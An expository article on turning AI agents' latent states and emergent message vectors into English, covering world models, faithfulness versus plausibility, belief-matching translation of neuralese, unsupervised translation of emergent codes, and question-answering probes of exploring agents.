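# Translating the Non-Linguistic Latent States of AI Agents into Natural Language

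## Latent states, imagined futures and what counts as a faithful description

Some AI agents, chiefly robots and game-playing programs, decide what to do by computing with vectors, which are long lists of numbers that a neural network produces from camera images and other sensor readings. Researchers call such a vector a *latent state*. It summarises the agent's situation, and other networks use it, without using words, to predict what will happen next and to choose an action. Since at least 2017, researchers have built systems that turn these vectors into sentences so that a person can find out, for instance, what a robot's controller predicts before the arm moves. Many of the sentences read well, but it is much harder to establish whether they report what is in the vectors. A fluent sentence about a mug on a table will sound right to anyone who can see the mug, even if the vector contains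 no information about it.

### An agent that imagines grasping a cup

In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) work with a robot arm that has learned from human demonstrations to pick up a mug by the handle, by the lip, or by reaching inside. Any of these grasps may lift the mug, but if it holds a guest's water, reaching inside puts the gripper in the drink. A robot that could predict the consequences of each grasp before moving could avoid reaching inside when the mug is full.

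A *world model* is a network that predicts how the latent state, or the scene, will change given an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts that most such systems share. An *encoder* takes the current observation o, such as a camera image, and returns the latent state z. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and a typical encoder reduces them to between 32 and 256. A *dynamics model* then takes z and an action a and predicts the next state, z′ = f(z, a). Many versions predict a probability distribution over next states instead of a single state, since a mug may slide or tip when the gripper nudges it.

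The dynamics model can run on its own output. The robot gives the model the present z and the first motor command of a handle grasp, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second command, and so on to the end of the plan. This sequence of predicted states is an *imagined rollout*. The robot can produce others for the lip grasp and the interior grasp from the same starting point, without moving the mug. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each prediction becomes an input to later ones, so both errors and corrections can continue to develop over many steps.

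Some systems also have an *image decoder*, a network that turns a latent state back into a picture or a video frame. Controllers often work without one. The controller in *LePlanner* (2026) plans in a space of 192 numbers, and its designers trained a decoder afterwards only so that people could look at the plans. Decoded pictures can mislead. A blurred object may reflect a weak decoder rather than a vague prediction, as *LePlanner* warns about one of its two decoders. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) notes that a world model can also produce plausible frames while missing the dynamics that matter for action.

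Finally there is the *policy*, the part that settles on an action. Designs differ in what the policy does with imagined futures, and this limits what a description of an imagined future could ever explain. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, built a robot arm controller that searches at the moment of action. An operator supplies a photograph of the goal, and the encoder turns it into a goal vector. The planner then tries many action sequences in the dynamics model and scores each by the summed absolute differences between the last imagined state and the goal vector. It refines the best candidates, executes only the first action of the winner, and searches again. Neither words nor decoded pictures enter the loop. (Latent states need not be small, either: this one has 16 × 16 × 1,408 numbers per frame, more than the image it came from.)

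*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) introduced DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning agent that uses imagined rollouts only during training. A policy network improves by acting inside these imagined sequences while a second network estimates how much reward will follow. When the agent acts in its real environment, the policy maps the current latent state directly to an action, without lookahead. An engineer could still run the dynamics model forward from that state and describe the result, but the description would be of a future that played no part in the agent's choice.

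### No chain of thought, and no dictionary

Many current language models write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer, so there is at least something to read. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why this text can be informative. First, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models, can carry out only so many steps in sequence without writing something down, so on hard enough problems the reasoning has to pass through the written words. Second, the model first learned from human text, so it tends to use words in their ordinary senses. They add that the record is incomplete and may not last, and that models that reason in a continuous latent space might not need to verbalise anything.

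The cup robot starts out in that condition. Its working memory is a vector, z. Training shaped z to help predict the next vector, reconstruct an image or earn reward, but never required its numbers to correspond to English.

Ordinary training doesn't give the individual numbers in a latent state fixed roles that could be listed in a dictionary, such as the seventeenth number for the height of the gripper and the fortieth for the angle of the handle. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) describes a small network trained several times from scratch on the same images of handwritten digits. The digits' coordinates differ from run to run, although the distances between the digits stay about the same.

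A single geometric correction, such as a rotation, may not be enough to adapt a dictionary from one copy of a network to another. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) compares five copies of each of several networks, where the copies differ only in their random starting points, and concludes that no single correction of this kind aligns their latent spaces. A dictionary for one cup robot may therefore be useless for a second robot of the same make.

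### Means of translation

So the mapping from vectors to words has to come from training. From here on, *translator* means any trained system that takes a latent state or a message vector and produces natural-language text.

- *Translating Neuralese* (2017) deals with agents that send each other vectors, and matches each message to the human phrase that would leave a listener with the same beliefs about the sender's situation.
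- Another approach trains a decoder to answer questions about a simulated room from the latent state of an agent that has explored it, with a *stop-gradient*, a block in training that keeps the translator's errors from changing the agent.
- Where an image decoder exists, a *vision-language model* (VLM), a model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text, can caption the decoded video of an imagined rollout.
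- Wu and colleagues leave out the video and feed the predicted latent states directly to a VLM that they have trained to narrate them.
- A further method maps the agent's vectors into a *shared image-text space*, such as that of OpenAI's CLIP model, in which pictures and sentences with the same content lie close together, so that one can look up the nearest sentence.
- Some designers train the agent or its world model to predict language along with everything else, which makes text one of the system's own outputs.
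- A natural language autoencoder consists of one network that writes a description of a vector and another that tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

Learning the mapping creates what *Probing the Latent World* (2026) calls the attribution problem. When a learned reader of vectors performs well, the success may come from structure in the vectors or from the reader's capacity to fit the answers. The problem is worse for a translator built on a language model, because the model has already learned a lot about mugs before it receives its first latent state, including that people and robots generally pick them up by the handle.

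### Faithful descriptions and plausible glosses

Earlier research on explaining language-processing systems faced the same difficulty and developed terms for it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's *plausibility*, or how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, or how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the model's decision. In the paper's example of an explanation that may be plausible but not faithful, someone adds a text generator to a finished model and trains the generator on explanations written by humans. The generator learns to write explanations that people would find good, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the model reasoned that way. Several of the translators above closely resemble this generator.

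Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a judge might see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, read a convincing explanation of it and take the explanation for the model's reasoning. Reading the explanation more closely would not protect the judge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can persuade whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. On this view, a study in which volunteers rate a robot's narrations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, however many volunteers take part.

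Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful, because it approximates a process and loses information. They want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, which is sensible for latent states too. A seven-word sentence cannot convey everything in 192 numbers, but whatever it does state should be encoded in them.

Their definition concerns decisions, but much of the text that translators produce describes situations, so this section uses slightly wider terms. A *faithful description* is text that states what the latent state represents or, in a stronger sense, what the agent's behaviour depended on. A *plausible gloss* is text that fits the scene and convinces a reader but does not depend on what the agent represented or used. *Confabulation* is a narrower term for a specific claim in a description that neither the described state nor its input supports, such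 as a mention of a spoon in the mug when there was no spoon. A gloss can be free of confabulation. For example, if a translator has access to the camera image and only captions it, the input supports every claim, but the text contains no information about z.

### Three questions about one sentence

Suppose the cup robot has imagined its possible grasps and picked one, and a translator describes the chosen rollout as "the gripper will hold the handle". A reader might first ask whether this is true of the world. That is the easiest question to check, at least for the plan the robot carries out, but rejected plans have no outcome to compare. The second question is whether the sentence describes what the latent state represents. The third is whether the robot's choice depended on the gripper holding the handle, so that it would have chosen otherwise had the rollout ended with the gripper on the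 lip.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, review how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "represents", and find several meanings. Saying that a state represents the handle may mean that it carries information about the handle, in that it varies with the handle's position. It may also mean that the information is useful for the task, that it is in a format the rest of the system could read, or that the system in fact uses it. The format matters because a powerful enough translator might extract information from z that the robot's own policy never could, just as only someone with the key can read an encrypted file.

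*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines representation so that a state represents handles only if the model sometimes draws on it for information about handles. Under that definition, if the answer to the third question is no, the answer to the second must often be no as well. There are exceptions, since a robot that generally draws on the handle's position may have chosen this particular grasp for another reason. A weaker definition, which requires only that the information be present in a form the agent's other networks could read, seems more useful for sorting translators, because it allows a description to be right about the state but wrong about the reason.

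A description can be true of the world without being faithful to the latent state. Suppose the encoder has reduced the mug to a plain cylinder, so the state contains a position and a height but no handle. The translator saw mostly handle grasps in training, so it writes "handle", and the gripper does close on the handle. Anyone who scored the description against a video of the grasp would mark it correct, even though "handle" came from the translator's training and not from the state.

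If the dynamics model predicts a firm grip on the mug's handle, but the real handle is wet and slips out, a sentence reporting a firm grip is false but faithfully describes the model's mistaken prediction. Someone investigating why the mug broke would want that sentence. Because of cases like this, the 2025 paper on explanations also requires that a state be able to misrepresent a thing before it counts as representing it. Such cases are also a reason not to train translators only on true statements, since a translator that always described what really happened would hide the robot's error.

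A sentence can also pass both of these checks without explaining the policy's choice. Suppose z contains the handle grasp and the grasp succeeds, but the policy chose the plan because it needed the shortest arm movement. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of small networks trained to read properties off a larger network's vectors, traces this gap to the reader network and the original model being trained separately. The reader's success shows that the information is available, but not whether the model uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) remarks. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also relays the worry that a reader network can learn to detect a feature that merely accompanied the intended one in its training data. For example, the robot's state might track a bright vertical edge, which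 handles usually produce, and the translator would still write "handle".

Finally, a robot's action can depend on a feature of the world even when the latent state being described plays no part in that dependence. Suppose the robot's policy proposes grasps directly from the camera image, while the translator reads only the world model's z, which still represents the mug as a cylinder. When the mug is turned so that its handle faces away, the robot picks a different grasp. Its choice depends on the handle, but through a route that bypasses z, so a sentence about handles drawn from z would be right about the robot only by luck. Readers couldn't tell this from the wording. Finding out takes an experiment that alters z and records whether the sentence and the action change.

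## Translating the messages of cooperating agents by matching listeners' beliefs

A vector that one agent sends to another is easier to translate than a robot's private latent state, because one can ask what the receiver could learn from it. In *Translating Neuralese*, Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein used this idea to build a dictionary between such vectors and short English phrases. Their hardest test is a driving game in which two cars that can't see each other have to reach their goals on a small grid of roads without colliding. At every step, each car sends the other a vector of 64 numbers.

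### Two cars that cannot see each other

Both cars run the same network. At each step, it takes in the car's own observation, a memory vector from the previous step, and the other car's latest message. It outputs an estimated value for each possible move, a new memory, and a new message. Training rewards the pair for their joint result. The training signal flows back through each message from the car that acted on it to the car that sent it, so the cars develop a code while they learn to drive.

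The cars might, for example, use the code to report their exact coordinates at every step, or only to announce when they enter and leave the intersection. An onlooker couldn't tell which from the numbers. Andreas and colleagues call such a code "neuralese".

A program that translates French into English usually learns from paired sentences in the two languages, but no such pairs exist for neuralese and English because nobody speaks both. One could create pairs by putting a person in the car's situation and recording what they type, but two speakers in the same situation may say different things. The slides for *Translating Neuralese* give the example of a difficult mathematical formula, to which one person responds "not sure" and another "yes". A translator that matches messages by the situations they occur in could therefore translate "not sure" as "yes".

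### Meaning as what a listener can conclude

Andreas and colleagues instead take the meaning of a message to be the belief it should produce in a listener. Let m be the message, s the speaker's situation, and c whatever the listener can see for itself. In the driving game, s consists of the car's position and direction, its goal and the map. Bayes' rule then gives the listener's belief:

p(s | m, c) = p(m | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(m | s′) · p(s′, c)

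The sum runs over every situation s′ that the speaker might be in. The listener starts with how common each situation is, given what it can see, then raises the odds of those in which a speaker would be likely to send m.

The same formula works for an English phrase w, given an estimate of how likely people are to use w in each situation. To get this estimate for the driving game, Andreas and colleagues recorded people playing it with each other and fitted a small network that predicts a player's phrase from the player's situation. For two simpler games, they used existing collections of human descriptions.

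To compare a vector with a phrase, they use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given context c it is

KL = Σ p(s | m, c) · ln [ p(s | m, c) / p(s | w, c) ]

The KL divergence is zero when the vector and the phrase lead to the same belief, and large when the phrase makes the listener dismiss situations that the vector makes likely. The score q(m, w) is the expected KL divergence over the contexts in which a speaker might use both, and the translation of m is the phrase with the lowest score. Averaging over contexts matters because two messages with different meanings can lead to the same belief in a single context. If the listener can see that only the northern road is open, "going north" and "moving" lead to the same belief, but in other contexts they can lead to different ones.

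### A worked translation

Computing q exactly would mean summing over every combination of situations for the two cars, so the procedure works from random samples. Suppose the message m has to become either "crossing" or "done", and that speakers use the three with the following likelihoods. (The numbers are invented. For a vector they would be probability densities, but only their ratios affect the result.)

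| Speaker's situation | Message m | "crossing" | "done" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the intersection | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Past the intersection | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Approaching the intersection | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

1. Draw a situation for both cars. Say the speaker is in the intersection.
2. Draw an alternative situation for the speaker that fits what the listener sees. Say the speaker is past the intersection.
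3. Work out the belief that each message produces over these two possibilities. The vector gives 0.8 to "in" and 0.2 to "past". For "crossing", the likelihoods 0.6 and 0.2 rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. For "done" they rescale to 0.2 and 0.8.
4. Compute the divergences from the vector's belief. For "crossing" this is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.75) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.25), or about 0.007. For "done" it is about 0.83.
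5. Draw again. This time the speaker is approaching and the alternative is that it is already in the intersection. The divergences come to about 0.09 for "crossing" and 0.19 for "done".
6. Average the draws, giving more weight to those in which a speaker would be likely to use both the vector and the phrase. For "crossing" the weights are 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 86% and 14% of the total, and the score is about 0.02. For "done" the weights are 80% and 20%, and the score is about 0.70.

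The dictionary entry for m is therefore "crossing". The real procedure takes more samples, tries every phrase on its list, and initially treats all the phrases as equally common.

### Right action, false belief

An obvious alternative was to choose the phrase that makes the listener act correctly. Andreas and colleagues call this the pragmatic view of meaning and their own the semantic view, and they illustrate the difference with an example about shapes.

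One language has a name for each of three shapes. Another has only the words "few" and "many", which describe the number of sides. A speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the target's size. The target is a large hexagon. The other many-sided shape is small, and the only shape with few sides is large.

The belief criterion translates "hexagon" as "many", which is true but leaves the listener unsure whether the shape is large or small. The pragmatic criterion picks "few", because a listener who hears "few" will certainly pull the "large" lever. This is the correct lever, but the listener is now certain of something false.

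Andreas and colleagues chose "many" because they wanted users to form true beliefs about what the system computes, as well as to cooperate with it. If cooperation were the only aim, "few" would be the better translation. Their choice seems clearly right for anyone who wants to inspect an agent, because a supervisor who reads "few" will be misled as soon as the task changes to one where the number of sides matters.

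Experiments with simple agents show that successful cooperation can hide this kind of disagreement for a long time. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025), two agents invent signals for a game with two states, red and green, and two actions, opening or closing a switch. The sender sees the state but not the action, the receiver acts without seeing the state, and the agents take turns in the two roles. Suppose red calls for closing the switch and green for opening it. When agent A is the sender, it uses "ba" for red, and agent B has learned to respond by closing the switch. When B is the sender, it uses "ba" for green, and A has learned to respond by opening the switch. Both get the full reward every time, although the meaning of "ba" depends on who sends it.

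In 1,000 repetitions, pairs of agents always reached full reward, but the receiver responded to the signal as the sender would have in only 49% of episodes. About 40% of the pairs always agreed and another 40% never did. When a third agent joined, average reward settled at 0.80 out of 1. Kondylidis and colleagues found that three agents who all play with each other from the start almost always end up with a shared code. The set-up is extreme, since the players share no observations apart from the signal and the reward, but it shows that a translation can't be verified by reward alone.

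### What the guarantees cover

Andreas and colleagues' first proposition limits how much reward can be lost by using a translator that ignores behaviour. It concerns a simplified game in which a speaker sends one message and a listener takes one action, for a reward between 0 and 1. The listener is rational, meaning that it picks the action with the best expected reward under its belief. If the translation's score q is at most D, the listener's average reward is at most √(2D) lower than that of a listener who knows the original code.

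The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that if the divergence between the two beliefs is D, the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(D/2) on average. The proof goes from the original belief to the translated one and back, counting this gap once in each direction.

With D = 0.02, about the score of "crossing" in the worked example, the reward can fall by at most √0.04 = 0.2. At D = 0.5 the permitted loss is 1, the entire range of the reward, so from that point the bound no longer limits the loss. This happens in the shapes example, where translating "hexagon" as "many" cuts the listener's belief in the hexagon from certainty to one half. The divergence is ln 2, or 0.69, and the permitted loss is 1.18. The actual loss is about 0.5, since the listener has to guess between the levers. The proposition also doesn't cover the driving game, in which the players act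 many times. Andreas and colleagues offer the proposition as intuition about idealised games.

Their second proposition deals with people who play in different ways. Some drivers in the game might give absolute positions, and others positions relative to the intersection. Suppose these strategies are *disjoint*, meaning that no phrase belongs to more than one of them, and that phrases from only one strategy match the agent's vectors exactly, with q = 0. Then the dictionary will translate every vector into a phrase from that strategy, even if few people used it. A translator that looks for the phrase people most often send in the same situations doesn't have this guarantee, because it will favor phrases from a popular strategy over those from a rare one.

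Requiring exact matches is demanding, and Andreas and colleagues relax only the disjointness condition, which they require only within each situation. If no person ever played the way the agent does, the procedure will still return the closest phrase on its list, even if the match is poor. A user would have to check the score to notice.

### Colours, birds and cars

In the two simpler games, both players see a pair of colours or a pair of bird photographs, and the speaker must indicate which one is the target. For the driving game, Andreas and colleagues paid online workers to play in pairs, told them they were driving in thick fog, and limited each message to three words. This produced 382 games on five road layouts, with more than 2,000 messages. The researchers kept 100 of the games for testing.

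The evaluation used a "model human" instead of real people to interpret the translations. This was a simple statistical model that scores how well the words in a phrase fit a situation. It chose between two candidates for the speaker's true situation, so random guessing would succeed half the time. The paper reports its agreement with real people's judgments as 83% for colours and 77% for both birds and driving. The results list the same three figures as the model's success rates on phrases that human speakers sent, so they may measure how often it recovers a human speaker's situation rather than how often it chooses as a human listener would.

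The table gives the model human's success rate with vectors translated in three ways and with phrases people wrote. The direct method picks the phrase that people use most often in the situations where the agent sends the vector.

| Game | Random phrase | Direct method | Belief matching | Human speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

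For colours, the model human did slightly better with the translated vectors than with human descriptions. Andreas and colleagues take this to mean that the agents had found a more effective way of distinguishing colours, and that translation preserved it. The individual translations are rough. One colour vector translates to "olive", "puke" or "pea". The bird vectors translate to phrases like "large bird" and "small brown", which suggests that the agents sorted birds by size and overall colour.

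The driving result is much weaker. Belief matching beats the direct method, but its accuracy in picking the right situation is only 57%, compared with 50% for guessing and 85% for an agent that knows the code. The translation loses most of the information in the cars' messages.

A second driving test translated in the other direction, from English to vectors. The experimenters replayed a recorded human driver's moves and messages and gave the agent translations of the messages. The agent earned an average reward of 1.35 with random translations, 1.49 with direct ones and 1.54 with belief matching, while two agents using their own code earned 1.93. The direct method and belief matching both led to 67% of games being completed, so the two were hard to distinguish by behaviour alone.

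*Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017) provides better evidence that agents' messages can resemble human ones. It applies a similar matching method to a game about sets of objects. When people and a network trained without any language described the same set, the interpretations of their messages agreed on nearly 90% of decisions about individual objects, including decisions about sets that neither was describing.

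### Where the dictionary stops

The method's one real strength as a source of faithful descriptions is that, once the dictionary exists, the translation depends only on the vector and not on the scene. If a car misjudges its position and sends the vector that usually means it is crossing, the translation will still be "crossing", which is faithful to the message even though the car is not crossing.

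The entries can only come from a fixed list, though. For birds, the list contains the 50 most frequent two-word phrases in the descriptions, and for driving, it contains the messages that people sent more than three times. A vector that combines a position with a warning is translated as whichever listed phrase is closest overall. Andreas and colleagues left composing new phrases to later work.

The procedure also needs to know how likely every situation is, and which situations remain possible given what the listener sees. The designer of a grid world with five maps can supply these probabilities, but nobody knows them for a real kitchen. The way situations are described also limits the meanings the procedure can represent. A driver's situation includes a position, a direction, a goal and a map, but not an intention to give way. The procedure can therefore represent the meaning of "after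 you" only by the situations in which people type it.

The agents' memory causes a less obvious problem. A car's message depends partly on what happened earlier in the game, but to keep the computation simple, Andreas and colleagues trained a separate model to predict messages from the current observation alone. The dictionary is based on that model, so if a vector means "I already waited for you once", the translation has to express it as a statement about where the car is now. This may explain some of the poor driving result, though the experiments don't test it.

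Finally, the belief being matched is that of an ideal listener who reasons by Bayes' rule. It captures what a message could tell someone, which is the weaker sense of representation from the previous section. The car that receives the message may ignore most of it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate* (2026) tests for this by intervening on the vectors that language models send each other in place of text. It adapts measures from earlier work on invented codes, which separately check whether a message varies with what the sender knows and whether it changes what the receiver does. A phrase from the dictionary could pass the first check and still have no bearing on the receiver's action.

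The vectors that language models send each other would also be hard to translate with any list of phrases. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these systems, one such message can carry a thousand to ten thousand times as much information as a step of ordinary text. Designers commonly use natural language for final answers and justifications, which people need to check, and vectors for the intermediate messages.

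A robot's private latent state is harder to translate this way, because no human player produces phrases in the same role. Andreas and colleagues suggest treating any case where one network encodes something for another to decode as a communication game. One can see natural language autoencoders as a game of this kind in which the message must be in English.

### Translation without people in the same game

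Belief matching used a shared game instead of paired sentences, but it still required people to play that game or describe the same things as the agents. Researchers later tried other ways to connect the two languages.

*Emergent Translation in Multi-Agent Communication* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2017) describes agents that learn to translate by communicating about pictures. One agent learns to describe images in English and another in Japanese, from separate sets of captioned images. Each also learns to pick out an image from the other's description. The Japanese-speaking agent thus learns to represent an English sentence similarly to the image it describes, so it can then describe the sentence in Japanese as if it were a picture. In a single-word version with six European languages, the top-ranked translation was right 56% of the time, against 53% for the best method that only compared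 images. However, Lee and colleagues trained the speakers on human captions throughout and never let them exchange continuous vectors. The method therefore teaches agents to translate between human languages and keeps them from developing a code of their own that would need deciphering.

*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) translates codes that agents invent for themselves. A sender sees a photograph and transmits six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a receiver uses them to pick the photograph out of ten. The translator starts as a language model with some training in English. The researchers then train it on separate sets of agent messages and English captions, with no pairing between them. It learns partly by translating text into the other language and back and trying to recover the original. The paper describes *Translating Neuralese*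 as having relied on paired messages and phrases. That is a little unfair, because *Translating Neuralese* linked the two only through the situations in which each occurs. The captions in the 2025 paper are also related to the messages, because they describe photographs from the same collection the agents see.

They used BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100, to score each translation's overlap with the closest of five human captions for the photograph. The average ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 depending on the game, against 0.07 for messages from untrained agents, so the trained agents' messages carry something the translator can use. The same system scored 5.7 on Chinese captions. A separate measure of fit between text and image gave 0.19 for the best translations, 0.15 for translations of the untrained agents' messages and 0.29 for real captions.

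These scores compare the text with the photograph, not the message, which is a serious weakness in measuring whether a translation captures what the agents communicated. In one of the games, all ten photographs contain the same kind of object, such as a giraffe, and the receiver still picks the right one about 70% of the time. The messages must therefore distinguish one giraffe picture from another. Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents rely on features such as camera angle, background and object size. A translation like "a giraffe standing in a field" would score fairly well but omit everything the receiver had used, making it a plausible gloss in the sense defined earlier. The translator also adds details that are not in the photograph, such as "and a mouse" at the end of one output. Levy and colleagues attribute this addition to training on captions of similar length.

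Translating messages remains difficult even when every training message is labeled with its true meaning. In UniReps' *Neural Babel*, a speaker sends 12 numbers that a listener uses to decide which of five objects to select, following a rule such as "red and circle". The listener selects correctly more than 99% of the time. A network trained on over a million messages paired with their rules recovered the exact rule in only 38% of cases, and a rule that selects the same objects in 43%. This was partly because the network chose each word separately and often produced nonsense, such as a rule with its parts in the wrong order. Messages for the same rule also varied considerably, so they probably contain more than the rule, perhaps including facts about the particular objects in view. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) uses an algorithm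 to extract recurring patterns from messages without assuming what they should mean, and a person can then interpret the patterns.

Some codes may simply be too poor to decipher without paired examples. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, analyse a stylised language that expresses relations between things, such as which animal eats which. With r concepts in the unknown language, n in the known one and N sample sentences, the translator's error is at most a constant times

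(log n) / (α²d) + (1/α) · √(r · log n / N)

Here d is the average number of relations per concept, and α measures how much the two languages agree about the facts. More sentences shrink the second term but don't change the first. If every concept takes part in only a few relations, several dictionaries will fit equally well, however much evidence there is. Two cars that only announce "entering" and "leaving" might well have a code like that. The theory concerns the structure of a language, not the variety of its messages, which may be why Levy and colleagues' most varied messages were not the easiest to translate.

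Without a reference translation, a fluent invention can look as good as a correct translation. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a check that uses only the translated text. The translator handles each turn of a conversation separately. A language model then compares the translated turns in their true order with the same turns shuffled, and judges which version makes more sense. If the translator were inventing every turn, the true order would win only half the time. The test would suit a driving conversation, since "approaching" should come before "crossing", but not the photograph game, whose single messages have no order to shuffle. A correct translator can also fail the test if the messages are very simple, and one that consistently swapped north and south would probably pass.

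Levy and colleagues suggest translating a message into English and then back into the agents' code, to see whether the receiver can still use it. If the English mentioned the giraffe but dropped the camera angle, the receiver should start choosing the wrong photograph.

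## Questioning an exploring agent through a decoder trained on simulator facts

An agent that acts alone sends no messages, so a translator for its latent state can't learn from what a listener would conclude from them. But if the agent acts in a simulator, the simulator keeps a list of what is in the room. Das, Carnevale and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering*, used such lists to train a network that answers English questions from an agent's latent state. The agent never saw the lists or learned from the questions.

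### The room and the questions

The simulator fills an L-shaped room with objects in 10 colours and 50 types, such as chairs, teddies, bathtubs and helicopters. Das and colleagues call these types shapes. The simulator randomly selects and positions the objects for each episode, which lasts 900 steps, or 30 seconds. The agent sees a 96-by-72-pixel image from its own position and can move, turn and pick things up. It earns a reward of 1 the first time it visits each object, regardless of shape or colour, and the rewards reset once it has visited them all.

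At each step, an image network condenses the picture into 500 numbers. An LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory of earlier steps, combines these numbers with that memory and the agent's last action and reward. The latent state here is the LSTM's hidden state, h, which the policy uses to choose an action. By the end of an episode the agent may be facing a bare wall, so anything it can report about the chair has to come from h.

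The question decoder is a second LSTM that starts with h as its memory. It reads the question at each of 12 steps and then picks one word from its vocabulary. Training compares this word with the simulator's answer and corrects the decoder's weights. The stop-gradient keeps these corrections from reaching the agent through h, because the agent would otherwise learn to remember whatever the questions are about.

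Das and colleagues used nine kinds of question, such as "What shape is the red object?", "How many blue objects are there?" and "Is there a cushion?" They scored the decoder's answer at the last step of the episode.

### What each agent learned, and what the decoder could read

The plain agent learned only from the exploration reward. Two others also learned to predict, each with an extra network that started from h, received the agent's next actions and simulated up to 16 steps ahead without seeing new images. CPC|A used contrastive prediction, in which the simulated state had to help a small network distinguish the real future frame from frames taken from other episodes. In SimCore, the simulated state had to let an image generator reproduce the future frame pixel by pixel. Pixel prediction is penalised for every object drawn in the wrong colour, whereas contrastive prediction can succeed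 with any detail that distinguishes the right frame.

Das and colleagues added two comparisons. A question-only agent received blank images, so its score measures how well an agent can do by guessing. They trained another agent without the stop-gradient, so it learned from the questions as well as from exploring.

| Agent | Overall | Shape | Colour of a nearby object | Counting a shape | Counting a colour |
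|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | 29% | 4% | 9% | 24% | 24% |
| Plain LSTM | 31% | 4% | 9% | 34% | 38% |
| Contrastive prediction | 32% | 6% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| SimCore | 60% | 72% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Trained on the questions | 63% | 96% | 72% | 45% | 57% |

The overall figures understate SimCore's advantage, because some of the nine kinds of question are easy to guess. For example, the question-only agent is right 70% of the time when asked whether a room contains equal numbers of two shapes, and SimCore is right 73% of the time.

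All the agents that could see explored well and visited every object more than once, so the plain agent had been close to everything the questions asked about. But the decoder named shapes and nearby colours from the plain agent's state no better than the question-only agent did. An agent can therefore tour this room successfully without retaining those facts in a form the decoder can read. An engineer who watched the tour and concluded that the agent had kept track of the red chair would probably be wrong. The decoder's answers would not reveal the mistake, because it always picks a word, even when it can't read the answer from the state.

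The plain agent beats the question-only agent by 10 points when counting shapes and by 14 when counting colours, which is an exception to Das and colleagues' conclusion that the states of non-predictive agents don't yield answers. One possible explanation, which the experiments don't test, is that the agent receives its last reward as an input and so could keep a rough tally of visits in h. That tally would help the decoder guess how many blue objects there are, even if h contained nothing about blue.

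The plain agent's result also does not hold for every agent trained without a prediction objective. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies such an agent in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Linear probes, which are among the simplest decoders, recovered the squares the agent would later step onto and the directions it would push the boxes from its internal state. An agent has to plan its pushes to solve Sokoban, but it can complete the exploration task without remembering that the chair was red.

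### Whether SimCore used the facts

SimCore's policy reads the same h as the decoder, but h may encode shapes and colours only because the image generator needed that information.

SimCore and the contrastive agent both collected more reward than the plain agent, but the decoder got almost nothing about shapes or colours from the contrastive agent's state. A readable memory of objects' shapes and colours was therefore probably not what improved that agent's exploration, and SimCore's higher reward may not mean that the facts were useful for exploring.

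Das and colleagues did not test whether SimCore's policy used the facts. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a suitable test for robot controllers. It distinguishes weak decodability (a probe can extract a signal) from steerability (the model acts on it). The experimenter alters a layer's activations so that the probe's output places a red mug higher than it is, then checks whether the robot reaches higher. In the L-shaped room, one could alter h until the decoder's answer changed from "red" to "blue" and watch where the agent went. Its path would probably stay the same, because the reward ignores colour.

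The editing test must be stricter for an agent with a running memory. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to change the immediate readout and also to produce the intended sequence of later states more reliably than random edits or edits aimed at something else.

Evidence from language models suggests that probes can often decode information that the model makes little use of. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a model's activations into features and compares those a probe relies on with those the model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output substantially more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Many of the probe's features therefore had little effect on the model's behaviour.

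### Deeper decoders and unseen pairs

The plain agent's state might contain the answers in a form too complicated for the decoder. To test this, Das and colleagues varied the number of steps the decoder takes before answering. With SimCore, accuracy rose between 1 and 12 steps and fell beyond 12. With the plain agent, the decoder stayed at chance on the shape question for every number of steps tested.

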